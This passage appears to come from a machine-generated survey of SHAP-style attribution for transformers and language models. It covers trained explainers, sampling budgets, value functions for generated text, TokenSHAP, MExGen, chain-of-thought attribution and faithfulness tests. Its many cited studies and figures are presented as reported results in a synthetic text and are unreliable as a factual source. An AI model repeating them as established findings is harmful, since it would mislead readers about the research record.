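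FastSHAP, an earlier method, does not need reference scores. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* explains that FastSHAP trains the explainer on Kernel SHAP's own regression problem. At each step, the software runs the original model on new coalitions and adjusts the explainer so that its scores better predict the model's outputs. It also shifts the scores so that they have the right sum. When Yang and colleagues adapted FastSHAP to text, its rankings matched the reference poorly, at 0.18 and 0.23. They had only enough memory to use 32 coalitions per text, so this was a weak test of the method.

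In November 2026, *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* introduced Seq2SHAP, which extends this approach to models that take text and images as input. Seq2SHAP runs the original model twice and passes that model's internal vectors to a small transformer, which predicts the scores. For one text-and-image model, Seq2SHAP took 0.13 seconds per example, compared with 23.37 seconds for Kernel SHAP with 1,500 coalitions.

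The paper reports correlations of about 0.99 with that Kernel SHAP reference, but these compare a single number per example, which measures how much the model relied on text rather than on the image. That number comes from averages over many tokens, so errors in individual scores can cancel out, and the correlations don't show that the individual scores were accurate. Kernel SHAP with only 200 coalitions also reached 0.99 by the same measure. Seq2SHAP can't explain a model that is available only through its inputs and outputs, because it reads the model's internal vectors.

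### Choosing and justifying a budget

No single number of runs suits every text, because the error depends on the length of the text and on how strongly its words interact. Covert and Lee propose a stopping rule that adapts to both. One stops when the largest standard deviation of any score is a small fraction t of the gap between the highest and lowest scores:

$$\max_i\,\mathrm{sd}(\hat\phi_i)<t\,\bigl(\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i\bigr)$$

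They suggest t = 0.01 as an example. At that level, two words whose scores differ by more than about 3% of the gap are probably in the right order.

The rule can also forecast how many coalitions are needed. Suppose ten batches of 500 coalitions, each with its own seed, give scores between about −0.4 and 1.1, and the largest standard deviation between batches is 0.06. The ratio is 0.06/1.5 = 0.04, four times the target of t = 0.01. Because the variance is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, reaching the target takes 16 times as many as in one batch, or 8,000. The ten batches already provide 5,000, so another 3,000 should be enough. With t = 0.05, the forecast is 320. In Covert and Lee's tests, early forecasts tended to be too high and became more accurate as the samples grew.

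For a transformer, the whole procedure could look like this:

1. *Count the parts.* For up to about 12 words, run all the coalitions, of which there are at most 4,096. SHAP's *Exact explainer* does this and leaves no sampling error.
2. *Decide how precise the scores need to be.* Saying that one word mattered more than another in a particular text requires a small error for both. An average over thousands of texts can tolerate more noise in each explanation, because independent errors partly cancel.
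3. *Run a pilot.* Take about 20 texts, including some of the longest, and explain each with several seeds. Use an estimator with paired sampling, and make each batch several times larger than the number of parts.
4. *Forecast the budget.* Apply the stopping rule to each pilot text and choose a budget that covers most of them. Check how many of the top five words the seeds have in common too, since readers mostly look at those.
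5. *Confirm the result.* Explain the pilot texts again at the chosen budget with two new seeds. If the conclusions change, increase the budget.
6. *If the budget is too expensive, change the question.* Scores for whole words or sentences need fewer runs than scores for tokens. A gradient method or a trained explainer may also be good enough, after a check against well-estimated SHAP scores on some of the texts.

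Repeated runs of Partition SHAP will usually agree even with far too few model runs, because it uses random numbers only to break ties between groups. A better check is to double the limit on model runs (max_evals) until the scores stop changing, and to look for neighbouring tokens with identical scores, which suggest unsplit groups. Repeating the analysis with a second tree then shows how much the conclusions depend on the grouping.

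Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind attributions. For estimated scores, readers also need to know the estimator, the number of model runs per text, the number of seeds and how much the scores vary between seeds. For Partition SHAP, they need the tree and the fixed-context setting. The software version also matters. For example, SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) for May 2026 include a correction to how another of the library's explainers calculated its evaluation budget.

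## Explaining generated text from large language models

SHAP divides a model's output among the words of the input by subtracting outputs from one another, so it needs a numerical output, such as a classifier's score. Because a chatbot's output is text, the user must first choose a rule that turns each answer into a number. The SHAP scores depend on this rule, which becomes part of the value function.

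### Turning an answer into a number

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call such a rule a scalarizer. The one they recommend, where it is available, is the average log-probability of the original answer:

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\ln p\,(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x_S)$$

Here y is the model's answer to the full prompt, ℓ is the number of tokens in y, and x_S is the prompt with only the parts in S kept. The software feeds the model the masked prompt followed by the original answer and records the probability of each answer token given everything before it, without having the model generate any new text.

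The shap library computes log-odds separately for each token of the output. SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* pairs the input "I know many people who are Russian." with the output "They love their vodka!" For the token "vodka", the base value is −9.30 and the log-odds with the full input are −6.92. "Russian" contributes 2.65, and the other input tokens together subtract about 0.26. When "Greek" replaces "Russian", it contributes only 0.16.

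Both sentences in the example were written by hand. Including "Russian" raises the probability the model gives "vodka" from 0.009% to only about 0.1%. The scores explain why this word became more likely, not why the model would write it.

Separate scores for each output token are precise but hard to read, since a summary of 25 tokens comes with 25 explanations. SHAP values are additive, so summing these explanations gives the explanation for the sum of the tokens' log-odds. "Russian" scores −0.49, −0.09, −0.02, 2.65 and 0.18 for the five output tokens, so its total is 2.23 and its average is 0.45. The average doesn't show that nearly all of the effect is on the fourth token.

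If a service returns only text, the value function can measure how similar the new answer is to the original. It can also be a task score, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Value function | Access needed | New answer for each masked prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the original answer | Probabilities of chosen tokens | No |
| Log-odds of each token in the original answer | Probabilities of chosen tokens | No |
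| Similarity to the original answer | Text only | Yes |
| Task score | Text only, plus a way to grade answers | Yes |

Some services return probabilities only for the few most likely tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that this may not be enough, because masking can make the original answer so unlikely that its tokens drop off the list.

### A summary explained in two ways

SHAP's tutorial *Text to Text Explanation* applies Partition SHAP to DistilBART, a transformer that summarizes news. Its example is an article about Welsh rugby, and the summary begins "New Welsh Rugby Union chairman Gareth Davies". The tutorial explains each token of the summary first with DistilBART's log-odds and then with a method that uses only text.

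Monteiro Paes and colleagues had to read the library's code to find out how the text-only route works. DistilBART generates a new summary of each masked article. A second model, which SHAP's documentation calls a similarity model, then takes the new summary as input and computes the log-odds of the original summary's tokens. In the tutorial, the second model is also DistilBART.

These are some of the scores for the word "New":

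| Passage of the article | DistilBART's log-odds | Text-only route |
|---|---|---|
| Davies succeeded a deposed chairman after elections | 1.057 | 0.263 |
| Davies, a former player, became | 0.920 | 0.249 |
| chairman on 21 October | 0.827 | 0.114 |
| Three players moved to a French club | 0.014 | 0.332 |
| All other passages | 2.077 | 2.236 |
| **Output minus base value** | **4.895** | **3.194** |

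With DistilBART's own log-odds, the three passages about Davies's election account for 57% of the total, which makes sense for the word "New". The text-only route scores a sentence about players' transfers highest. Both columns satisfy local accuracy, but they explain different quantities. The text-only score depends on how the whole summary changes when a passage is removed, and it can change even if the passage has nothing to do with "New".

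The two kinds of value function also gave different results in larger tests. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared scores from a text-only rule modelled on shap's with scores from log-probabilities. The cosine similarity between the two sets, which is 1 for identical patterns of scores, was about 0.61 for news summaries and 0.78 for question answering. BERTScore, which compares the two answers using a language model's internal vectors, came closer than the shap-style rule to the log-probability ranking on the summaries.

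They also showed explanations to 88 machine-learning practitioners. Between 55% and 60% thought the BERTScore version better explained how the model had produced its summary, while about 35% chose the log-probability version. These judgments measure the explanations' plausibility rather than their faithfulness to the model.

### TokenSHAP

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, designed a method for models that return only text:

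1. Split the prompt into n tokens or words and record the model's answer to the full prompt.
2. Make n shorter prompts, each with one word missing.
3. Add a random sample of other word combinations. A setting called the sampling ratio determines what share of all combinations to use.
4. Get the model's answer to each of these prompts.
5. Compare each answer with the original using TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives rare words more weight. The cosine similarity of the two lists of numbers is v(S).
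6. For each word, subtract the average similarity of the prompts without it from the average of the prompts with it.
7. Rescale the scores so that they are comparable across prompts.

Despite its name, TokenSHAP does not generally compute Shapley values. If step 6 covers every coalition, the result is the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory, which gives all coalitions equal weight. In the earlier example "refund demanded urgently", the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The Banzhaf values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1.25, although the output rises by only 1. If step 3 adds no combinations, a word's score shows only whether removing that word changed the answer more than removing an average word did.

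Measuring similarity by shared words can also be misleading. "Take the tablets" and "Do not take the tablets" share most of their words but give opposite instructions, while two answers with the same meaning may share none. *SalaMAnder*, discussed below, also criticizes the value function as indirect.

To evaluate TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions. A good method should give these words less importance than the original words. The average difference in importance was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores contain no information about the model, so about half of TokenSHAP's difference could be due to noise or the way the test scales the scores. The test also assumes that an inserted word has no effect, although a stray word can change an answer.

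A second experiment compared TokenSHAP's estimates with scores computed from all combinations. Adding random combinations to the n shorter prompts improved accuracy only once the sampling ratio reached about 0.4. At that ratio, the model must generate around 400 answers for a ten-word prompt and more than 400,000 for a 20-word prompt.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

Language models usually draw each token at random from the predicted probabilities, so the same masked prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that this can break local accuracy. Suppose a prompt has two parts, A and B. The value of the answer to A alone has a weight of +1/2 in A's score and −1/2 in B's, so it cancels out when the scores are added. If the software generates that answer twice, and uses a value of 0.6 when calculating A's score and 0.8 when calculating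 B's, the total is off by 0.1.

Their remedy is to generate one answer per coalition, store it and reuse it wherever the coalition comes up. This restores exact additivity and, with ten parts, reduces the number of answers needed from 10,240 to 1,024. But the scores then depend on one random draw per coalition, and the exact sum may make the model seem less random than it is.

Averaging several answers per coalition reduces the noise. Additivity still fails if the software draws new answers each time it evaluates a coalition, but storing and reusing the averages restores it.

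Naudot and colleagues tested these ideas on gpt-4.1-mini by asking it to name a likely disease from a list of four to ten symptoms. The version that reused stored answers stayed closest to the full calculation with fresh answers, and leave-one-out fluctuated most. The full calculation was noisy, so it was an imperfect reference.

Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, removes most of the randomness. The scores then apply to that setting, which may differ from the one users have. Explaining the log-probability of a fixed answer avoids the randomness entirely, because the model doesn't generate any text.

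### Long prompts

A prompt may contain several retrieved documents and thousands of words. MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, starts with large units and refines only those that matter:

1. Divide the prompt into paragraphs or sentences and score each one.
2. Select the sentences with the highest scores. In the tests, this meant up to three for summaries and one for question answering.
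3. Split the selected sentences into phrases or words, keep the others whole, and score all the units again.

For an article of 30 sentences with 20 words each, splitting only three sentences into words gives 87 units instead of 600. The SHAP version of MExGen also limits which coalitions it tests. To score a unit, it masks at most two others at a time, chosen from the two neighbours on either side. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of units, but the method can't detect an interaction between the first and last paragraphs.

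MExGen was better than Partition SHAP at finding the text whose removal changed the output most, though the margin varied. For DistilBART's summaries of one news dataset, MExGen's SHAP version scored 14.7 and Partition SHAP scored 10.7. For Flan-UL2, a larger model that the researchers could access only through its text inputs and outputs, the scores were 21.2 and 20.0. The tests used three older models, none of them a modern chatbot.

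Naudot and colleagues use a sliding window instead. They compute Shapley values for a few neighbouring parts while keeping the other parts in place, then move the window by one part and average the results. With 20 parts and a window of three, this requires generating at most 144 answers. The scores no longer have to add up to the total effect, and two parts with identical effects can get different scores because parts at the ends fall into fewer windows.

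*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids querying the model for each explanation. The method collects the model's prompts and answers and trains a surrogate to distinguish real pairs from mismatched ones. It then uses the surrogate to train a small network that marks the prompt sentences most relevant to a chosen sentence of the answer. The method is fast, but the network returns a yes or no for each prompt sentence, not a signed score. Rezaee and colleagues describe the method as observational, so a marked sentence may match the answer without having influenced it.

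Sentences can also be too coarse, for instance when a reader wants the source of one number in an answer. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to TokenSHAP, traces single answer tokens to tokens in the supplied documents. It stores a vector for the text leading up to each document token and finds the stored vectors closest to the vector for the answer so far. These neighbours vote on the next token, and each document token's Shapley value measures its effect on the vote. The calculation is fast and needs no random sampling, but it requires internal vectors, and the scores explain the vote, not the language model's own prediction.

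### Instructions that have to stay

Masking an instruction such as "Summarize this article" changes the task, so we learn little about the article from the new answer. The simplest remedy is to keep the instruction in every coalition and score only the rest of the prompt. The base value is then the output for the instruction alone, and the scores measure what the other parts add to it. MExGen lets users exclude fixed parts of a prompt, such as the label "Context:" or the question, from scoring.

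This doesn't help if the instructions are what one wants to explain. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies skills, files of rules, examples and scripts that an AI agent reads before a task. Deleting a script but keeping the rule that refers to it breaks the file. The paper's method, SkillSV, therefore lists which parts depend on which, and adds parts only in orders that keep every partial file usable. The value of a partial file is the agent's average score on a set of tasks, so the result describes the file's general usefulness rather than a single answer.

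SkillSV removes each unit in two ways, by deleting it and by replacing it with neutral text of the same length. Replacement measures the value of the unit's content. The difference between the two scores measures the harm caused by the unit's length, provided the filler really is neutral.

Li and colleagues tested SkillSV with an agent running GPT-5.5 on four sets of tasks. On spreadsheet tasks, the instructions raised the agent's score from 27.5% to 77.5%, a gain of 0.50, and the unit values added up to 0.48. Leave-one-out scores for the same file added up to −0.50, as if the instructions had lowered the agent's score. Across the four sets, the SkillSV values recovered between 95% and 104% of the gain. Contributions along any joining order add up to the gain automatically, so this result mainly shows that the small samples of tasks were representative and that stopping some runs early caused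 little error.

In a more practical test, an editor used the values to decide what to delete or condense, shortening the files to 69% of their original length on average. Mean performance fell by 1.3 percentage points. Li and colleagues call the compression lossless, but the uncertainty is large. For the mathematics tasks, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 14.5 points to a gain of 4.8.

### Reasoning before the answer

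Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each masked prompt then produces a new chain as well as a new answer, which takes a lot of compute. The resulting attributions also don't show whether a sentence in the prompt affected the answer directly or through the chain.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that keeps the original chain fixed. It removes one unit at a time, either a sentence of the prompt or a reasoning step, and measures the log-probability of every later step and of the answer. It then fits a linear surrogate to each of these log-probabilities, with one coefficient per earlier unit. A five-sentence question followed by 40 steps and a one-part answer takes 46 altered runs, plus one for the original text. The surrogate has the same form as SHAP's, but its coefficients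 are not Shapley values, because the basic version removes only one unit at a time.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five sets of problems. They removed the highest-ranked units and measured the effect on the model's log-probabilities. On school mathematics problems, AttriCoT outperformed Thought Anchors by up to 15–30%, depending on the model. Thought Anchors is an earlier method that also masks one sentence at a time.

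Because AttriCoT removes single steps, it shares leave-one-out's problem with redundant parts, such as a step that repeats an earlier result. It also keeps the rest of the chain fixed, so its scores don't show what the model would have written without a step. Finding that out requires generating new chains, which takes much more computation. Although Wei and colleagues call AttriCoT a black-box method, it needs the text of the reasoning and its log-probabilities, so it can't explain the output of a service that hides either.

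The choice of units also matters when explaining generated text. *SalaMAnder* (2025) computes Shapley values for whole mathematical expressions because splitting them into tokens breaks up their meaning.

### One hundred adjectives in a prompt

*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) used Kernel SHAP to test whether adjectives in an instruction, such as "academic" or "bold", affect how well a model answers exam questions. The players were 100 adjectives drawn at random from a list of common ones. The questions were five from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The value function was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the method needed only the model's text output.

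For each of the 285 questions, Malmqvist sampled 200 coalitions, so each model produced 57,000 answers. Including the follow-up experiments, the five models produced about 1.4 million answers. The models were o3, gpt-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-R1, all released in 2024 or 2025.

The adjectives that mattered most differed between models. The rankings for o3 and gpt-4o-mini, both from OpenAI, had a correlation of 0.44, while those for models from different companies were almost unrelated. Two models also answered 50 questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test. Each model's rankings on the two tests were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.002 and 0.019. Only one of the top ten adjectives was the same on both tests, which is the overlap expected by chance.

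Malmqvist concludes that every model has a few powerful adjectives, which vary by model and task. Sampling error could explain much of this pattern. Two hundred coalitions provide only two model outputs for each of the 100 scores, and the BERT rankings described earlier were unstable even with thousands of coalitions. The study's code includes an optional script for correcting outliers above 1,000, although a Shapley value for a 0-or-1 outcome must lie between −1 and 1. Repeating the MMLU experiment with a second seed would show how much of the ranking is due to sampling error.

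The evidence that a few adjectives have much larger effects than the rest is also weak. In three of the four comparisons, the top ten adjectives accounted for 13–14% of the total effect, compared with 10% if all adjectives had equal effects. In the fourth, Llama 3 on MMLU, they accounted for 29%. All the top adjectives passed a significance test, but the test used the same data that was used to rank them.

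A follow-up experiment is more convincing because it used only the top five adjectives for each model, with 100 coalitions per question. Five adjectives have just 32 possible coalitions, so sampling error was much smaller. Malmqvist put the adjectives before the question, after it, or in a request to act as an expert with those qualities:

| Model and adjective | Before the question | After the question | As an expert persona |
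|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, "sarcastic" | −0.072 | −0.255 | −0.136 |
| DeepSeek-R1, "zany" | −0.253 | −0.230 | −0.118 |
| DeepSeek-R1, "advanced" | −0.005 | −0.039 | +0.049 |
| Phi-3, "long" | −0.037 | −0.138 | +0.008 |
| gpt-4o-mini, "academic" | −0.006 | +0.009 | +0.003 |

The word "sarcastic" lowered Llama 3's share of correct answers by about 25 percentage points on average when it was placed after the question. Both "sarcastic" and "zany" lowered accuracy in every position. The persona wording reversed the sign of the score for ten of the 25 combinations of model and adjective in the paper's table, although the number given in the text is nine. Several of those scores were so close to zero that the change of sign means little.

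## Testing whether the scores match the model's behaviour

An attribution can look sensible and still misdescribe the model, so researchers distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. A faithful explanation matches what the model does, and a plausible one highlights the words that people would pick. The newsgroup classifier from the background section relied on the word "posting" to file a message under atheism, although the word has nothing to do with the topic. An explanation that named religious words instead would have been more plausible but less faithful.

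Researchers measure plausibility by comparing the top-scoring words with words that people have marked as important. Delaunay did this for one small decision model. On sentence pairs with three options, annotators had highlighted 59% of the top words from leave-one-out, 57% of those from Kernel SHAP and 22% of randomly chosen words. On emergency notes, 55% of leave-one-out's top words and 48% of Kernel SHAP's came from the sentences that described the key symptoms. Leave-one-out was slightly more plausible on both tasks, but Kernel SHAP was more faithful on both by the measures explained below.

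Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested text by text whether explanations that agree more with people are also more faithful to the model. They scored tokens in three language models with attention and with gradients, using 350 to 490 sentence pairs for each combination of model and method. The correlation between agreement with people and faithfulness was never stronger than 0.04, positive or negative. Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore can't replace testing it on the model.

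### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

The usual faithfulness tests remove words in the order of their scores and record how the prediction changes. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class on the full text. For the k words with the highest scores,

$$\text{comprehensiveness}_k=p(x)-p(x\text{ without the top }k)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}_k=p(x)-p(\text{only the top }k)$$

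Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should weaken the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should preserve it. Researchers usually average each measure over several values of k; Delaunay used 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

A deletion curve continues until no words remain. Suppose a classifier gives "truly moving but slow film" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and SHAP ranks the words "moving", "truly", "film", "but", "slow". A random ranking puts them in the order "film", "but", "truly", "slow", "moving". These are invented probabilities after each removal:

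| Words removed | SHAP's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For SHAP, comprehensiveness is 0.45 with one word removed and 0.60 with two, an average of 0.525, compared with an average of 0.03 for the random order. The area under the curve, with the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1, is 0.41 for SHAP and 0.82 for the random order. A smaller area is better because a good ranking makes the probability drop early.

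Suppose "moving" alone gets 0.86 and "truly moving" gets 0.94. The sufficiency values are then 0.04 and −0.04, which average to zero. The second is negative because leaving out "slow" makes the text more positive than the original.

These tests use only the order of the scores. Doubling every score would not change the results, even though the scores would no longer add up to the output.

### When the test shares a flaw with the scores

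SHAP scores and deletion tests both rely on the model's outputs for texts with words missing. Suppose a classifier labels "hardly a dull moment" as positive but "hardly dull moment" as negative. If SHAP masks words by deleting them, it may give "a" a high score. A deletion test then removes "a", the probability of the positive label drops, and the score seems right. Both results depend on the same ungrammatical phrase, so their agreement is weak evidence about how the classifier handles ordinary sentences.

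The problem also makes comparisons between methods unfair, because attention weights and gradients involve no removal of words. In July 2026, Firmawan and Darnoto, in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, compared SHAP with attention on four transformers. They trained each model on film reviews and, separately, on Twitter posts labelled as hate speech or not. For 200 texts from each dataset, they replaced the top one, three or five tokens with the mask symbol and measured the average change in the model's confidence. With five tokens, the changes in percentage points were:

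| Model | Film reviews, SHAP | Film reviews, attention | Twitter posts, SHAP | Twitter posts, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.7 | 28.4 | 33.8 | 21.3 |
| RoBERTa | 47.1 | 31.7 | 37.4 | 23.5 |
| DistilBERT | 38.5 | 26.1 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| DeBERTa | 49.3 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 25.1 |

SHAP's tokens had about 1.5 to 1.6 times the effect of attention's. With a single token, the ratio was between 1.6 and 1.8.

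The test probably favoured SHAP, because Firmawan and Darnoto computed its scores with the shap library's text masker, which by default uses the same mask symbol as their test. They included no random tokens for comparison, gave no confidence intervals and trained each model with a single seed. They took attention scores only from the last layer. However, the BERT comparison described earlier did include random scores, and SHAP beat attention alone there too, so the direction of the result is credible even if its size is not.

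The hate-speech results are less reliable. Firmawan and Darnoto attribute the smaller effects to slang and implicit meaning. A simpler explanation is that only 5.8% of the posts are hate speech, so most of the sampled posts must have been harmless, and hiding a few words in a harmless post rarely makes it hateful. The classification results are also inconsistent. DeBERTa's accuracy of 91.3% is below the 94.2% that a classifier would get by labelling every post "not hate". With so few hateful posts, that accuracy allows a macro F1 score (an average over both classes that combines precision and recall) of at most about 76%, but the paper reports 89.8%.

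The study also tested how stable the rankings were on 50 neutral sentences. Its formula is for the correlation between the SHAP and attention rankings, but the results list a separate correlation for each method, so it is unclear what those numbers measure.

Training the model on masked text, a remedy discussed earlier, would also make the test inputs less strange to it. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained their own model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked tokens.

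### Random baselines and a second way of removing words

Removing almost any part of a text can change the output, so a large drop doesn't prove that an explanation found the right words. ICE, which stands for Intervention-Consistent Explanation, compares each explanation with random choices:

1. Keep the top 20% of the tokens and remove the rest.
2. Measure how much of the prediction survives.
3. Do the same for 50 random sets of tokens of equal size.
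4. Calculate the win rate, the share of random sets that the explanation beats. Chance is 50%.
5. Repeat the test with a second removal method.

The measure in step 2 is

$$R=\frac{p(\text{kept tokens})-p(\varnothing)}{p(x)-p(\varnothing)}$$

where p(∅) is the output for an empty text. R is 1 if the kept tokens preserve the whole prediction and 0 if they do no better than the empty text. One removal method is deletion. The other, retrieval infill, replaces the missing tokens with tokens from other texts in the dataset and filters out words that would give away the label.

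Basu and Chakraborty illustrate the procedure with a sentence that calls a film gorgeous, witty and seductive. The model outputs 0.78 for the full sentence and 0.50 for empty text. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the output is 0.72, so R = 0.22/0.28 = 0.79, and the explanation beats 46 of 50 random sets (92%). With infill, the output is 0.61, R falls to 0.39 and the win rate falls to 68%. They call the second result "weakly faithful", although a win rate above 60% counts as faithful by their own thresholds.

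A win rate for one text is weak evidence. If four of the 50 random sets do at least as well as the explanation, the formula in ICE gives a p-value of (1 + 4)/(50 + 1), or about 0.10. The main experiments therefore averaged over 500 texts per dataset.

Those experiments covered four English tasks and seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and scoring method had a win rate below 50%, so a user would have done better to pick tokens at random. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which sometimes gave the top score to an opening "a" and ignored the adjectives.

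Changing the removal method made a large difference in a few cases. These are win rates for attention:

| Model and task | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1, full film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.2, full film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-2, film-review sentences | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |

In five of the 28 combinations of model and task, the switch moved attention's win rate across 55%, the level above which Basu and Chakraborty see evidence of faithfulness. But half of the 28 win rates changed by less than about 3 points, and only three changed by more than 20. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, while infill gave higher ones on full reviews for four of the seven models. A likely reason is that deleting 80% of a long review badly damages the text.

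Replacing tokens with mask symbols worked worst. In a small test on GPT-2, attention's win rate was 59.8% with deletion and about 13% with either of two mask symbols. The 13% win rate is so far below chance that it suggests the symbols disrupted the model's predictions, rather than that attention picked exceptionally bad tokens.

The main ICE experiments didn't include SHAP, so they show how far such tests can be trusted, not how well SHAP does. Delaunay's audit allows a similar check on SHAP itself. Delaunay computed the scores by deleting words and then tested the same rankings twice, first with deletion and then with a mask placeholder. The table gives each method's average comprehensiveness minus that of a random ranking:

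| Task | SHAP, deletion | Leave-one-out, deletion | SHAP, placeholder | Leave-one-out, placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, three options | 0.463 | 0.396 | 0.287 | 0.229 |
| Sentence pairs, yes or no | 0.407 | 0.310 | 0.232 | 0.185 |
| Emergency notes, three options | 0.397 | 0.377 | 0.315 | 0.274 |
| Emergency notes, yes or no | 0.370 | 0.330 | 0.255 | 0.226 |

SHAP's advantage over the random ranking was 21% to 43% smaller when the test used a different removal method from the one used to compute the scores. But it remained large, and SHAP stayed ahead of leave-one-out on all four tasks. Deletion alone therefore can't explain SHAP's good results, though both removal methods produce unnatural text and may share other flaws. The figures come from one small model and 100 inputs.

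### Rules with a known answer

With ordinary text, nobody knows which words the model used. Delaunay avoided this problem by using the code-word rules mentioned earlier. A routine medical note, for example about a minor sunburn, contained a code word such as "saffron", and the model had to answer "immediate" when it saw that word, whatever the symptoms. The rule was stated in the question, and the explanation method masked words only in the note, so the rule was never masked. A faithful explanation therefore had to rank the code word highest.

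The test makes sense only if the model obeys the rule. The two smallest models often ignored it, and one of them never followed it on the three-option question. The models with at least 3 billion parameters followed it in 85% to 96% of cases. Delaunay explained only cases in which the model had obeyed, taking up to six for each model and type of rule, and pooled the results from six models. The scores below give the share of the top-ranked words that were code words, counting one top word for each code word that mattered:

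| Rule | Kernel SHAP | Leave-one-out | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.085 |
| One code word, with different capitals | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.035 |
| Either of two code words | 0.982 | 0.640 | 0.073 |
| Any of three code words | 0.968 | 0.663 | 0.325 |
| Both of two code words | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.241 |
| One code word and a lookalike | 0.869 | 0.762 | 0.012 |

SHAP clearly beat leave-one-out when any one of several code words was enough, which is the "1 OR 1" problem from the background section with code words in place of the ones. The two OR rules together involved only 27 different notes, but the difference was statistically significant. When the model needed a single code word, or two together, leave-one-out did about as well as SHAP and needed far fewer model runs.

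Redundancy also occurs in ordinary text. In the stroke note discussed earlier, removing any single word changed the probability by less than 0.01. The five words that leave-one-out ranked highest were "minutes", "droop", "glasses", "arrived" and "insistence", and only "droop" describes a symptom.

However, a planted rule is an easy test because one odd word determines the prediction, whereas a film review may contain dozens of weak cues. A method that passes may still do badly on real text, although failing the test indicates a serious fault.

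SHAP also found the code words without revealing the rule. Two code words get similar scores whether the model needs both or only one. Delaunay suggests running the model on four versions of the note to tell these cases apart. All four leave out the other words of the note, and they contain both code words a and b, only one of them, or neither:

$$v(\{a,b\})-v(\{a\})-v(\{b\})+v(\varnothing)$$

The same calculation gave 3.5 for "not" and "bad". Suppose the probability of "immediate" is 0.01 with neither code word and 0.98 with both. If either word alone gives 0.97, the result is −0.95. If either word alone leaves the probability at 0.01, the result is 0.97. A negative result therefore indicates that either word is enough, and a positive result indicates that both are necessary. The sign was correct in 98% to 100% of Delaunay's cases.

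The signs for pairs of words can help an observer predict the model's behaviour. Delaunay asked four other language models to guess a decision model's answers on 55 notes without seeing the rule. The largest was right 80% of the time, both with no explanation and with SHAP scores alone. When it also received the signs for pairs of words, its accuracy rose to 98%. A second model improved almost as much, but the other two improved little or not at all. The study is small and covers only one decision model.

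### Interventions inside the network

Another way to avoid strange input texts is to change the model's internal state instead of the text. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* with GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's internal vector as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many such features correspond to a recognisable theme.

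Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a probe to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from their features at one layer. SHAP then scored the features by their effect on the probe. They intervened by setting a feature to zero or increasing it inside GPT-2, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

SHAP's ranking of 116 features correlated only weakly with the size of the effect of increasing each feature (0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural network). The correlations with the direction of the effects were −0.054 and −0.157, neither significant. The linear probe's weights did better on direction, at 0.410. SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much more closely, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80 for the neural network, so agreement between explanation methods is poor evidence that any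 of them is right.

The result for direction is less damaging to SHAP than it looks, because it uses scores averaged over 2,000 sentences. With a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation. Averaged over many sentences, that difference is close to zero, and its sign depends largely on which sentences were sampled. Scores for single sentences are a fairer test. Among features active in the sentence, these scores had a weak positive correlation with the direction of the effects, averaging 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network.

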